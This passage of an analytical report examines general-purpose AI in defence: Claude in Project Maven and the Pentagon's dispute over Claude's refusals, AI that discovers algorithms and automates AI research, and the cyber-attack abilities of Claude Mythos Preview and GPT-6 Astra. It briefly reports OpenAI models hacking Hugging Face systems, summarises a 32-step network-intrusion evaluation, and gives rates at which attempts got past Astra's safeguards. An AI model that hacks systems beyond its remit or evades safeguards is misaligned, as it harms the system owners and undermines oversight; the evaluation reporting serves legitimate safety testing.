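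Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) seems right to argue that Claude was one component of a much larger system, so commentators were wrong to treat it as the main driver of American targeting. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* suggests that the war's new feature was the scale and pace of the strikes. Both also depended on how many aircraft and missiles were available, so the number of targets struck doesn't measure the AI's contribution.

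### Tasks, costs, staff and errors

The two kinds of model differ most clearly in their range of tasks. The 2017 software recognised 38 classes of object. A single language model can summarise a report, compare two plans and draft a briefing for a general.

Adding new tasks also takes less work with a language model. To make an image-recognition network recognise a new type of missile launcher, a team has to collect and label pictures of it, then retrain and test the network. A language model may need only a written instruction, such as "list every site where the number of trucks has doubled this week". Palantir offers Maven users a tool for building such functions without writing code. Two people told Reuters that Palantir had built several Maven workflows with Claude, so the model may have helped to extend the system it was part of, which an image-recognition program could not do.

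Testing reduces the saving. Somebody still has to check whether the model lists the right sites, and doing that properly could take weeks even if the instruction took a minute to write.

The most widely quoted figure for Maven's effect on staffing comes from exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. A targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS calls this the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity, but it wasn't a controlled experiment. The larger cell worked in a real war against an enemy who could surprise it, while the smaller one worked in an exercise and had two decades of improvements in communications and sensors as well as Maven.

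Most or all of the exercises also took place before Claude was available on classified networks, so the hundredfold saving in staff is evidence for image recognition and connected databases, not for general-purpose models.

The only published estimate of how much language models speed up targeting comes from an unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery. In Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, the official says that they make it five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Suppose that finding and approving a target once took ten hours. Image recognition would reduce this to one hour, and a language model would reduce it further to 12 minutes. If an aircraft then needed two hours to reach the target, the total would fall from 12 hours to 3, and then to 2 hours and 12 minutes. Even on the official's figures, the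 language model would save 48 minutes, compared with nine hours for image recognition.

No error rate for the language models in Maven appears to be public, so their errors are hard to compare with those of the image-recognition models. They are also harder to notice. An analyst can look at a yellow box and see that the "tank" inside it is a tractor. To check a summary of 50 reports, the analyst has to read the reports, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. Palantir says that people remain responsible for choosing and approving targets, but their approval is a weaker safeguard if they have only read the model's summary.

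### Who else can use the same model

The model that helped American officers plan strikes came from the same family that civilians use to write marketing emails. Such a range of uses is normal for a general-purpose technology, though unusual for a weapon. NATO allies also use Maven. American companies don't sell their models to the Chinese or Russian armed forces, but those forces can run open-weight models, including Chinese ones. RUSI lists both countries' militaries among those that already use AI in targeting.

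A rival with an equally good language model would still lack most of Maven. It would need its own satellites and drones, labelled pictures of its enemies' equipment, and software connecting all of this to its weapons. The general-purpose model is probably the easiest part to obtain. Maven's advantage comes from secret data and years of integration work, which are much harder to replicate.

Public access also creates a risk like the one KataGo faced, because an enemy can search the civilian version for weaknesses that the military version may share.

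### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's July 2025 contract with Anthropic restricted the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When the two sides renegotiated it, the Pentagon demanded permission for "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused. On 27 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, declared the company a supply chain risk and gave the military six months to stop using its products. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, while the Pentagon was still using Anthropic's software.

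Removing Claude took longer than planned. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Maven had switched to other models months earlier. He claimed that its users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok faster. But *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, cites several people who said the military was still using Claude in the last week of September. Michael has an interest in describing the change as a success, while some of the BBC's sources are contractors who work with the Pentagon. Both accounts could be partly true if a few uses of Claude continued after the main switch. On 5 October, a little over seven months after Hegseth's order, the Pentagon said it had stopped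 using Anthropic's products.

Hegseth had based the designation on two laws, which Anthropic challenged in separate courts. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the designation under one law was invalid and unconstitutionally punished the company for speaking publicly. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government's main evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that a refusal during combat could lead to deaths, whether or not the company meant any harm. The dissenting judge read the law as requiring hostile intent.

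Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out weaknesses in the government's case. Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and the government abandoned its claim that the company could manipulate the military version after delivering it. The majority still relied on the fact that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, with support from 17 former national security officials. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports their warning that the ruling would discourage companies from adding safeguards. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November.

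Google's withdrawal from Maven in 2018 showed that the state depended on companies that could leave, and general-purpose models deepen that dependence. A program that labels trucks does the same thing whatever its user intends, but the developer of a general-purpose model has to decide during training which of millions of possible requests the model should refuse. A military that buys the model also gets those decisions.

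The American government still had a lot of power over its supplier. It could ban Anthropic because OpenAI, Google and xAI were willing to provide comparable models. Michael admitted that relying on one model had been a mistake even apart from the dispute. Most US allies have no such choice of domestic suppliers. If they build their planning systems around American models, a company could refuse uses it considers wrong, and Washington could press the company to cut off their access. General-purpose models may therefore give the countries that host the leading developers influence over their allies as well as an advantage over their rivals.

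### Is adoption still the limit?

Many defence experts think that the kind of AI matters less than whether an armed force can absorb it. Pruet and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, expect general-purpose models to change international security more than image recognition does. But they also quote Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, as saying that AI's effect on the military depends mostly on "the assimilation process". This view is more credible because OpenAI included it despite selling models to the Pentagon, which gave it little reason to play down what they could do.

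One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government computers. The official blamed the way the Pentagon had set up its unclassified AI service, which could not run agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) or work inside an email inbox. The Pentagon is also short of secure computing, which it needs because it can't train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre. James Mazol, a senior research official, described the shortage as one of the Pentagon's biggest challenges.

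But the kind of AI can also affect how hard it is to adopt. Al-Monitor (2026) notes that many more people could use Maven once they could ask questions in plain language instead of learning a specialised interface. That may help explain why the number of users doubled in about eight months, although Mazol attributed the growth to the Iran war. A smaller staff might also have provoked resistance from officers whose posts were at risk, which the 2017 software did not do. So far there is little public sign of such resistance, perhaps because commanders still make the final decision.

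There are also limits outside the software. The United States struck an average of about 342 targets a day in the first 38 days of the war, and Stanley questioned whether its supply chains could sustain that kind of fighting for months or years. The BBC's sources said the military was still using Claude in operations against Iran in late September, seven months after the first strikes. Maven had greatly sped up finding and attacking targets but had not ended the conflict.

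## AI that writes algorithms and does AI research

Horowitz expects general AI to design algorithms for new problems, whereas programs that dogfight or label trucks do little to help their owners invent anything. Some narrow systems have also found new algorithms, so this ability alone doesn't separate general AI from narrow AI. DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) found new ways to multiply matrices, and its AlphaDev (2023) found new ways to sort numbers. Both learned by AlphaZero's method.

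### How AlphaTensor turned multiplication into a game

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and computers spend much of their time multiplying matrices when they train or run a neural network. Suppose the first grid has a₁ and a₂ in its top row and a₃ and a₄ in its bottom row. The second grid has b₁ to b₄ in the same arrangement, and the answer has c₁ to c₄. The textbook method calculates the top-left entry of the answer as

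c₁ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₃

Multiplying two 2×2 matrices the standard way takes eight multiplications, two for each of the four entries in the result. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that needs only seven. It multiplies sums of entries, such as (a₁ + a₄)(b₁ + b₄), then adds and subtracts the products so that the unwanted terms cancel. The method saves more on larger matrices, because it also works when each entry is itself a block of a larger matrix.

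Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, describe how they made the search for such methods into a game for one player:

1. The game starts with a three-dimensional table of zeros and ones that records which products the answer needs. For 2×2 matrices the table has eight ones. One of them is at the position (a₁, b₁, c₁), because c₁ includes a₁b₁.
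2. On each move, the player chooses one multiplication: some combination of the a's, some combination of the b's, and the entries of the answer that the product will go into.
3. The program subtracts that multiplication's contribution from the table. The move costs one point.
4. The player finishes when every number in the table is zero. The list of moves is then a correct method, and the number of moves is the number of multiplications it needs.

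The textbook method clears one of the eight ones with each move. Strassen's product (a₁ + a₄)(b₁ + b₄), which goes into both c₁ and c₄, clears two, but it also puts −1 in six places that held zero, and later moves have to remove those. A good move can therefore leave the table with more nonzero entries than before, so the player has to plan ahead, as in Go.

AlphaTensor planned with a neural network and a tree search, but DeepMind had to adapt both. Go has a few hundred possible moves per turn, while most of these matrix games have more than a trillion, so the network suggests a sample of moves for the search to consider. Each game is a puzzle that is very hard to solve but easy to create by working backwards from a solution. Fawzi and colleagues created five million puzzles this way and trained the network on the solutions as well as on its own games.

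AlphaTensor's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, where Strassen's method, applied twice, needs 49. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, applying the new method repeatedly takes about 229 million multiplications instead of 282 million, or 19 per cent fewer. But it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, so it is of little use for neural networks, which mostly calculate with ordinary numbers. AlphaTensor also found improvements in ordinary arithmetic, such as multiplying a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 one with 76 multiplications instead of 80.

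DeepMind also rewarded AlphaTensor for how fast its methods ran on a particular chip. It found methods that ran faster than Strassen's on an Nvidia GPU and others that did so on a Google TPU, but a method tuned for one chip did not do well on the other. A rival with different chips would have gained less from copying these methods.

### AlphaDev's sorting routines

AlphaDev played a similar game, in which it built programs from the basic instructions that a processor follows. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) explain that each move adds one instruction to a program. The game then runs the unfinished program on test inputs, such as three numbers in every possible order, and rewards AlphaDev for correct output and speed.

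In one of its discoveries, AlphaDev shortened a standard routine for sorting three numbers by one instruction. The routine calculated the smallest of A, B and C. AlphaDev left C out of this calculation because an earlier step had already made sure that B was no larger than C.

| Task | Best human design | AI's design |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply 4×4 matrices, modulo 2 | 49 multiplications | 47 |
| Multiply a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 matrix | 80 multiplications | 76 |
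| Sort three numbers | 18 instructions | 17 |
| Sort four numbers | 28 instructions | 28 |
| Sort five numbers | 46 instructions | 42 |

Software that sorts long lists calls these short routines repeatedly. AlphaDev's versions made sorting up to 70 per cent faster for lists of five items but only about 1.7 per cent faster for lists of more than 250,000, where the short routines account for less of the work.

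Mankowitz and colleagues at DeepMind also tried an older technique that makes random changes to a program and keeps the ones that help. When it started from nothing, it failed to find the best routines even after trying far more programs than AlphaDev did. When it started from a nearly perfect routine, it matched AlphaDev on all three fixed-length sorts in the table and used less computing. AlphaDev still did better on more complicated routines that handle lists of different lengths.

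Both systems were narrow even though they wrote algorithms. AlphaTensor's moves could only describe multiplications, so it had no way to express a sorting routine. People chose the problems, saw that they could be treated as games, and built the games. The words "for new problems" therefore matter more in Horowitz's definition than the word "algorithms".

DeepMind's methods also gave no country an advantage once the company had published them. It released AlphaTensor's results and contributed AlphaDev's sorting routines to a standard library for C++, which several million people use. Programmers in any country could get the faster sorting by updating their software. Even if DeepMind had kept the routines secret, a list of 17 instructions would have been easy to steal.

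### AlphaEvolve: a language model proposes and a test decides

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses a language model to write code, so people don't need to design a new game for every kind of problem. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the user supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is software that runs each new program and scores it.

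AlphaEvolve keeps a pool of programs. It shows the language model some of the better ones and asks for changes, and the evaluator tests the results. Programs that work and score well join the pool, and the cycle repeats. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations. The system also keeps some variety in the pool, for example by letting groups of programs evolve separately, because the best early program may lead to a dead end.

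*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of AI systems for science, describes how one system, AlphaEvolve, has worked on data-centre scheduling, matrix multiplication routines and computer circuit design. DeepMind reported that a scheduling rule written by AlphaEvolve recovered, on average, 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also made an important routine in the training of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, 23 per cent faster, which reduced Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. Since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, Gemini had helped to speed up the training of its successors.

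A 1 per cent saving is worth having when a training run costs many millions of dollars, but it is small compared with the normal rate of progress. By one common estimate, better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a 1 per cent saving takes a little over three days.

AlphaEvolve has since found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method. AlphaTensor's earlier 47-multiplication method works only in arithmetic modulo 2. Researchers have also used AlphaEvolve to prove new limits on how well any fast method can approximate the shortest route through a set of cities. In 2026 others used it to speed up a form of encryption that lets a computer process data without decrypting it.

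AlphaEvolve needs an automatic test to score its answers, and all of these problems have one. Writing the test can be most of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months discovering constraints they hadn't thought to state and adjusting the scores until the system gave valid answers. A government could use such a system to speed up the code in a radar, because running time is easy to measure, but it would struggle to write a program that scores proposals for a new kind of radar.

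Open-source versions of AlphaEvolve, such as OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, appeared within months. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes another, which equals or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, and reports good results with open-weight models. The developers of these versions had the advantage of knowing which scores were achievable, and they could not run AlphaEvolve itself for a direct comparison. Even so, a state that wanted this ability could have had most of it for free by the end of 2025. It could not have copied Google's savings, which depended on having Google's data centres.

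### How much AI research do the models do?

Some tasks in AI research, such as making a routine run faster, have quick tests. Choosing which ideas to pursue does not, because an idea that helps a small model may not help a large one, and checking whether it does can take weeks on thousands of chips.

In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure of how much of this work its own model, Claude, does. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains the measure's six-level scale, which the research institute Epoch AI developed. At level 0 people do everything, and at level 5 AI works with no human involved. At level 3, "collaborates", AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, "leads", a person gives a general instruction and supervises while AI completes most of the task. Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent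 in February. It collaborated or led in more than 90 per cent.

None of the work reached level 5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* says this level would require an AI system to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use, all without human involvement.

Anthropic measured its own work for the index, drawing on internal records such as Slack messages and using its own models to rate the tasks. Other laboratories could not check the result without seeing the same records, and a small change in what counts as "most of the task" could move a lot of work from one level to another. The rise from 1 to 26 per cent is too large to come from such judgements alone. But the index measures who does the work, not how fast the company's models improve. It would still be 26 per cent if Claude led those tasks at the same speed as the people who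 used to do them.

OpenAI made a comparable claim in *Research acceleration* in the same month. It said that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined research tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to complete. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours still needed human help.

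AI already does very well at research when researchers can give it a clear target. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which nine AI agents closed 97 per cent of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23 per cent. It also reports that Anthropic now has trouble reviewing code as fast as Claude writes it. The company calls this an example of Amdahl's law, the rule that the gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by the remaining parts.

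Suppose a research project takes 100 days: 40 to write code, 20 to review it and 40 to run experiments. If AI writes code ten times faster, the project takes 64 days, making it about 1.6 times as fast. If AI writes code instantly, the project still takes 60 days. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that doesn't mean its research is moving eight times faster.

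### When progress would speed itself up

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". People now call the general idea recursive self-improvement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, applies the term to a whole research organisation of people, AI agents, tests and computers, if each round of improvements makes the next easier. The process need not involve a program that rewrites its own code. The analysis also warns that AI doing a growing share of the work does not show that recursive self-improvement is happening.

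Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to work out how strong the effect would have to be. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. Better algorithms make a more capable model, the model makes research more productive, and the research finds better algorithms. How strong this loop is depends on three numbers multiplied together:

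- **The return to research.** Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, while research effort has also roughly tripled. Growth in effort has therefore produced about equal growth in efficiency, which gives a value of 1.
- **The effect of better algorithms on capability.** The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Cunningham and colleagues estimate this effect at 6.5, which means that doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points.
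- **The effect of capability on research.** This is the proportional increase in research productivity from one more ECI point. Nobody has measured it properly, so call it x.

Progress keeps accelerating by itself if

1 × 6.5 × x > 1

or if x is greater than about 0.15. Each extra point on the index would have to make research at least 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have passed the threshold if switching from one to the other had increased its research output by 15 per cent.

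The evidence suggests a lower figure. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI made engineers any faster. In a survey for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, the company's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

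Cunningham and colleagues think that even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a separate survey by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, technical workers reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 per cent per point. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, also from September 2026, found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. That is a different test, since a company could double its pace once and then stay there, but its result also suggests smaller gains.

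The 9 per cent is an average over a period in which AI went from being of doubtful help to doing much of the coding, so the latest points may matter more than the earlier ones. Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people in 64 per cent of comparisons, up from 50 per cent for models from 2025. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Chips are too scarce for a company to make such a change lightly, although the share may have started near zero.

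In August 2025 a group of experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective computing, which combines chips and algorithms, would triple by 2029, and a group of skilled forecasters gave 8 per cent. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a 60 per cent chance of an AI system able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Clark knows more about the inside of a leading laboratory than most forecasters do, but he was answering a different question, because a system could build its successor without speeding up progress if each improvement were harder to find than the last.

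### Experiments, chips and narrow gains

A shortage of computing power could stop the loop long before AI ran out of ideas. In 2024 OpenAI used only about a tenth of its research and development computing for the final training of its models, and most of the rest for experiments. Even if AI suggested ten times as many ideas, the company would still need chips to test them.

Some algorithms also pay off only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

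C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose capability is the square of the smaller of two numbers, A for the quality of the algorithms and T for the computing used in training. If both are 10, capability is 100. An AI researcher that raised A to 1,000 overnight would not increase capability, because T would still be 10. Doubling T to 20 would then raise capability to 400. Real algorithms are unlikely to depend this much on scale, and companies may have found so many that favour large training runs because they were planning large runs anyway. A laboratory that could not get more chips would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well in smaller runs.

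Some of the improvements that AI finds most easily also have a ceiling. If a routine already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed, the best possible version is only twice as fast. Most of AlphaEvolve's successes in Google's data centres are of this kind. A laboratory's progress might speed up while AI finds these improvements, then return to its old pace once few are left.

Even a lasting acceleration could be narrow. AI might improve quickly at finding algorithms, writing software and proving theorems, where computers can check the results, but slowly at work that is harder to judge. A state with such a system could pull far ahead in mathematics or materials design without getting better at diplomacy. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a general one, though they add that a narrow system might discover a method that makes models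 learn everything faster.

### What a six-month lead could become

If two developers in different countries improve their AI in exactly the same way, but one started six months earlier, the leader stays six months ahead. If capability doubles every 12 months, the leader's AI is always 2^(6/12), or about 1.4, times as capable as the other's.

Now suppose AI speeds up research, so that the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes 20 per cent less time than the one before. The second takes 9.6 months, the third about 7.7 and the fourth about 6.1. Both developers start at a capability of 1.

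| Months since the leader started | Leader | Rival | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 24 | 5.0 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 36 | 17.4 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| 48 | 150 | 43 | 3.5 |

The rival is six months behind in every row, but six months of progress means much more at the end than at the beginning.

If algorithmic efficiency is what doubles, the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues implies that a ratio of 1.4 corresponds to a little over two ECI points. A ratio of 3.5 corresponds to about eight, or half the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8.

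The 20 per cent is an assumption chosen to show the effect, and no one has measured it. The example also can't continue for long, because the doubling times add up to 60 months and capability would become infinite at the end of the fifth year. Economists call this an intelligence explosion in the strict sense. Something would slow growth before then. If the 9 per cent estimate is roughly right, today's progress still depends on hiring more people and buying more chips, and the steady ratio of 1.4 is the better guide for now.

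### How copying and shortages limit the lead

The calculation depends on how far the rival trails the leader, and copying shortens that delay. If spies, published papers or departing employees let the rival reach each level three months after the leader instead of six, the ratio at month 48 is 2.0 instead of 3.5. With a delay of one month, it is about 1.3. Faster progress makes both holding a lead and stealing from the leader more valuable.

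A stolen model would also help its new owner do research, though not necessarily as much as it helps the developer. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic had more than 30,000 AI agents working on research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. A rival with the same model and a tenth of the computing power could run about 3,000. To keep up, it would also have to steal each new model from a company that might have improved its security.

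A shortage of chips or experiments can cap the ratio even if nobody copies anything. If both developers run into such a shortage during the third doubling, and every doubling from then on takes 7.7 months, the ratio settles at 2^(6/7.7), or about 1.7. If the shortage stopped progress altogether, the rival would catch up six months later.

The effect is the opposite if only the rival runs short of computing. If the rival kept doubling every 12 months while the leader accelerated as in the table, the leader would be about 13 times ahead at month 48. Under those assumptions, control over the supply of chips would matter more than the original six-month lead. That control would not guarantee a lead, because the leader also needs more computing and may have trouble getting it. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the United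 States.

A leader might also slow down on purpose. OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 after finding that its models had hacked systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If rivals did not pause too, a six-month pause would use up the entire lead in this example.

So far the public evidence suggests that no company is far ahead. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares models on the Arena leaderboard, where people vote for the better of two answers and their votes are converted into Elo ratings, which are also used in Go. In March 2026 the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of one another. The best model from the Chinese company DeepSeek was 79 points behind Anthropic's, so voters would have preferred Anthropic's answer about 61 per cent of the time.

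These ratings measure which answers people like, and a model that writes slightly better answers might be a much better researcher. They also cover only released models. A laboratory whose best model was speeding up its research would have good reason to keep that model private for a few months. Its public models might then remain level with everyone else's while its real lead grew, and rival governments would find it hard to detect that lead.

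## General-purpose models in cyber operations: Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

States break into each other's computers to steal secrets, and in a war they may also try to cut off an enemy's electricity, communications or supplies. In 2026 two general-purpose models became so good at this that their developers restricted access. Anthropic let only selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI reserved the most advanced cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra for approved users.

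AlphaGo Zero learned only the game its designers had chosen. Cyber skill can come from much broader training, because breaking into a system takes many of the same abilities as maintaining one. A programmer fixing a fault reads the code, guesses what is wrong, runs a test and revises the guess, and someone looking for a security flaw does much the same. A model that gets better at coding and at working through long tasks without help is therefore likely to get better at cyber attacks too. The Decoder reports that the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, sees Mythos Preview's cyber skills as a by-product of wider gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding.

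The pace of progress fits that view. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures cyber tasks by the time a human expert would need for them. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of task the best models could complete 80 per cent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or increased almost sixfold per year. From METR's data, it calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering. But the rates could also be similar because companies trained their models separately for each kind of work.

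### The 32-step attack

AISI has tested the cyber skills of AI models since 2023. Some of its tests are puzzles that each require one skill, such as finding a weakness in a website. No model could complete the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, completed 73 per cent of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

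An attack on a real organisation combines many such skills. To test whether models can combine them, AISI built a simulated company network of about 20 machines, called "The Last Ones". The attacker starts with a foothold in the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulation, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed a second simulation, involving industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had never completed it. The improvement came from an update to an existing model, so a government that watched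 only for product launches would have missed it.

The simulated network was an easier target than many real ones. Nobody was defending it, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and AISI had built in a route to the final objective. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them, but AISI can't say whether it would succeed against good defences. A military headquarters should have good defences, but a small company that supplies it may not.

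The tests may also understate what the models can do. AISI stopped each attempt after 100 million tokens (the pieces of words a model reads and writes), and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit. It solved AISI's six longest standalone tasks on every attempt, including one that would take an expert around 12 hours. The set has no harder tasks, so AISI can't tell how much further the model could go or whether progress has permanently sped up.

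### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI rates the dangers of its own models under a set of rules called the Preparedness Framework. For cyber attacks, the highest level is Critical. A model reaches it if it can do either of the following:

- find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems and build working attacks on them, without human help
- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when a person gives it only a general goal.

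On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level for Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September, the first time the company had given it to any model.

Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in its training data, OpenAI made another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate assessment led by experts, it found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and built working attacks from them.

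The security firm Irregular worked with OpenAI to evaluate GPT-6 Astra. Its paper, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, ran many of the tests itself and worked with Irregular on the others. A high rating advertises how capable the product is, but this one also obliged OpenAI to add safeguards and delayed parts of Astra's development and release, so the company had commercial reasons both to want the label and to avoid it. The results are good evidence that Astra can attack well-protected software, but weaker evidence that it can attack a well-protected organisation, where people may notice an intruder and respond.

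### Who could use the models

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small group of large American technology companies through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. It also gave AISI early access. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, governments wanted independent checks of what the model could do, and AISI could provide them because it had run the same tests on earlier models.

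Anthropic was alone at this level for only about two weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and it finished the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, pointed out on 30 April that AISI had found the two models comparable and that GPT-5.5 was already generally available. Its public version had safeguards against misuse, but Anthropic could no longer keep this level of skill within a small group by restricting its own model.

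With Astra, OpenAI restricted some abilities instead of the whole model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the general release on 3 September. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cyber work, and OpenAI planned to admit more defenders later through its Daybreak Blue programme. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

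Astra's safeguards are better than earlier ones but still imperfect. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick its models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of getting past the model, someone who made eight attempts would succeed at least once about half the time. In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, and OpenAI also has separate software that looks for misuse and can stop it. But a foreign intelligence service could still pay for many accounts and keep trying for a long time.

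Britain reacted quickly. By 15 April Richard Horne, head of its National Cyber Security Centre, had published a letter in the *Financial Times* on how defenders could keep their advantage. The centre also advised organisations to improve their basic security and gave guidance on using AI to look for flaws.

Countries without access to these models have fewer options. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of export controls on advanced AI, argues that access is becoming part of a country's cyber defence and that another state can take it away. It compares a country without access to a poorly funded organisation with old computer systems, whose attackers have the new models while its own staff can't use them. A country can end up in this position because of the price, a lack of infrastructure or a foreign government's decision. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) makes a similar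 comparison with air forces. A country that flies foreign aircraft depends on the supplier, and one that relies on borrowed aircraft carriers may lose them when it needs them.

AISI's early access for testing put Britain in a better position than most countries without a leading developer of their own. But Britain still depends on American companies for the right to run a model across its hospitals and power companies.

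### Finding flaws to repair them

Attackers and defenders look for the same flaws in software. If a program's maker finds a flaw first, it can publish a fix before anyone exploits it. The same model could therefore make cyber attacks more or less common, depending on who uses it first and how fast people install fixes.

Project Glasswing made it possible to measure how access to Mythos Preview affected cyber defense. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) used every publicly disclosed software flaw to compare the American companies that had the model with Chinese and Russian technology companies that did not. Relative to the Chinese and Russian companies, the companies with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed. They disclosed about 150 per cent more high-impact flaws and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

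The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two-thirds because companies disclosed more flaws. The number of exploited flaws did not change. Suppose companies disclose 100 flaws and attackers exploit six. If companies then disclose 300 and attackers still exploit six, the share falls from 6 per cent to 2 per cent, although no attacks have been prevented. The more useful finding is that hundreds of extra disclosures did not lead attackers to exploit more flaws.

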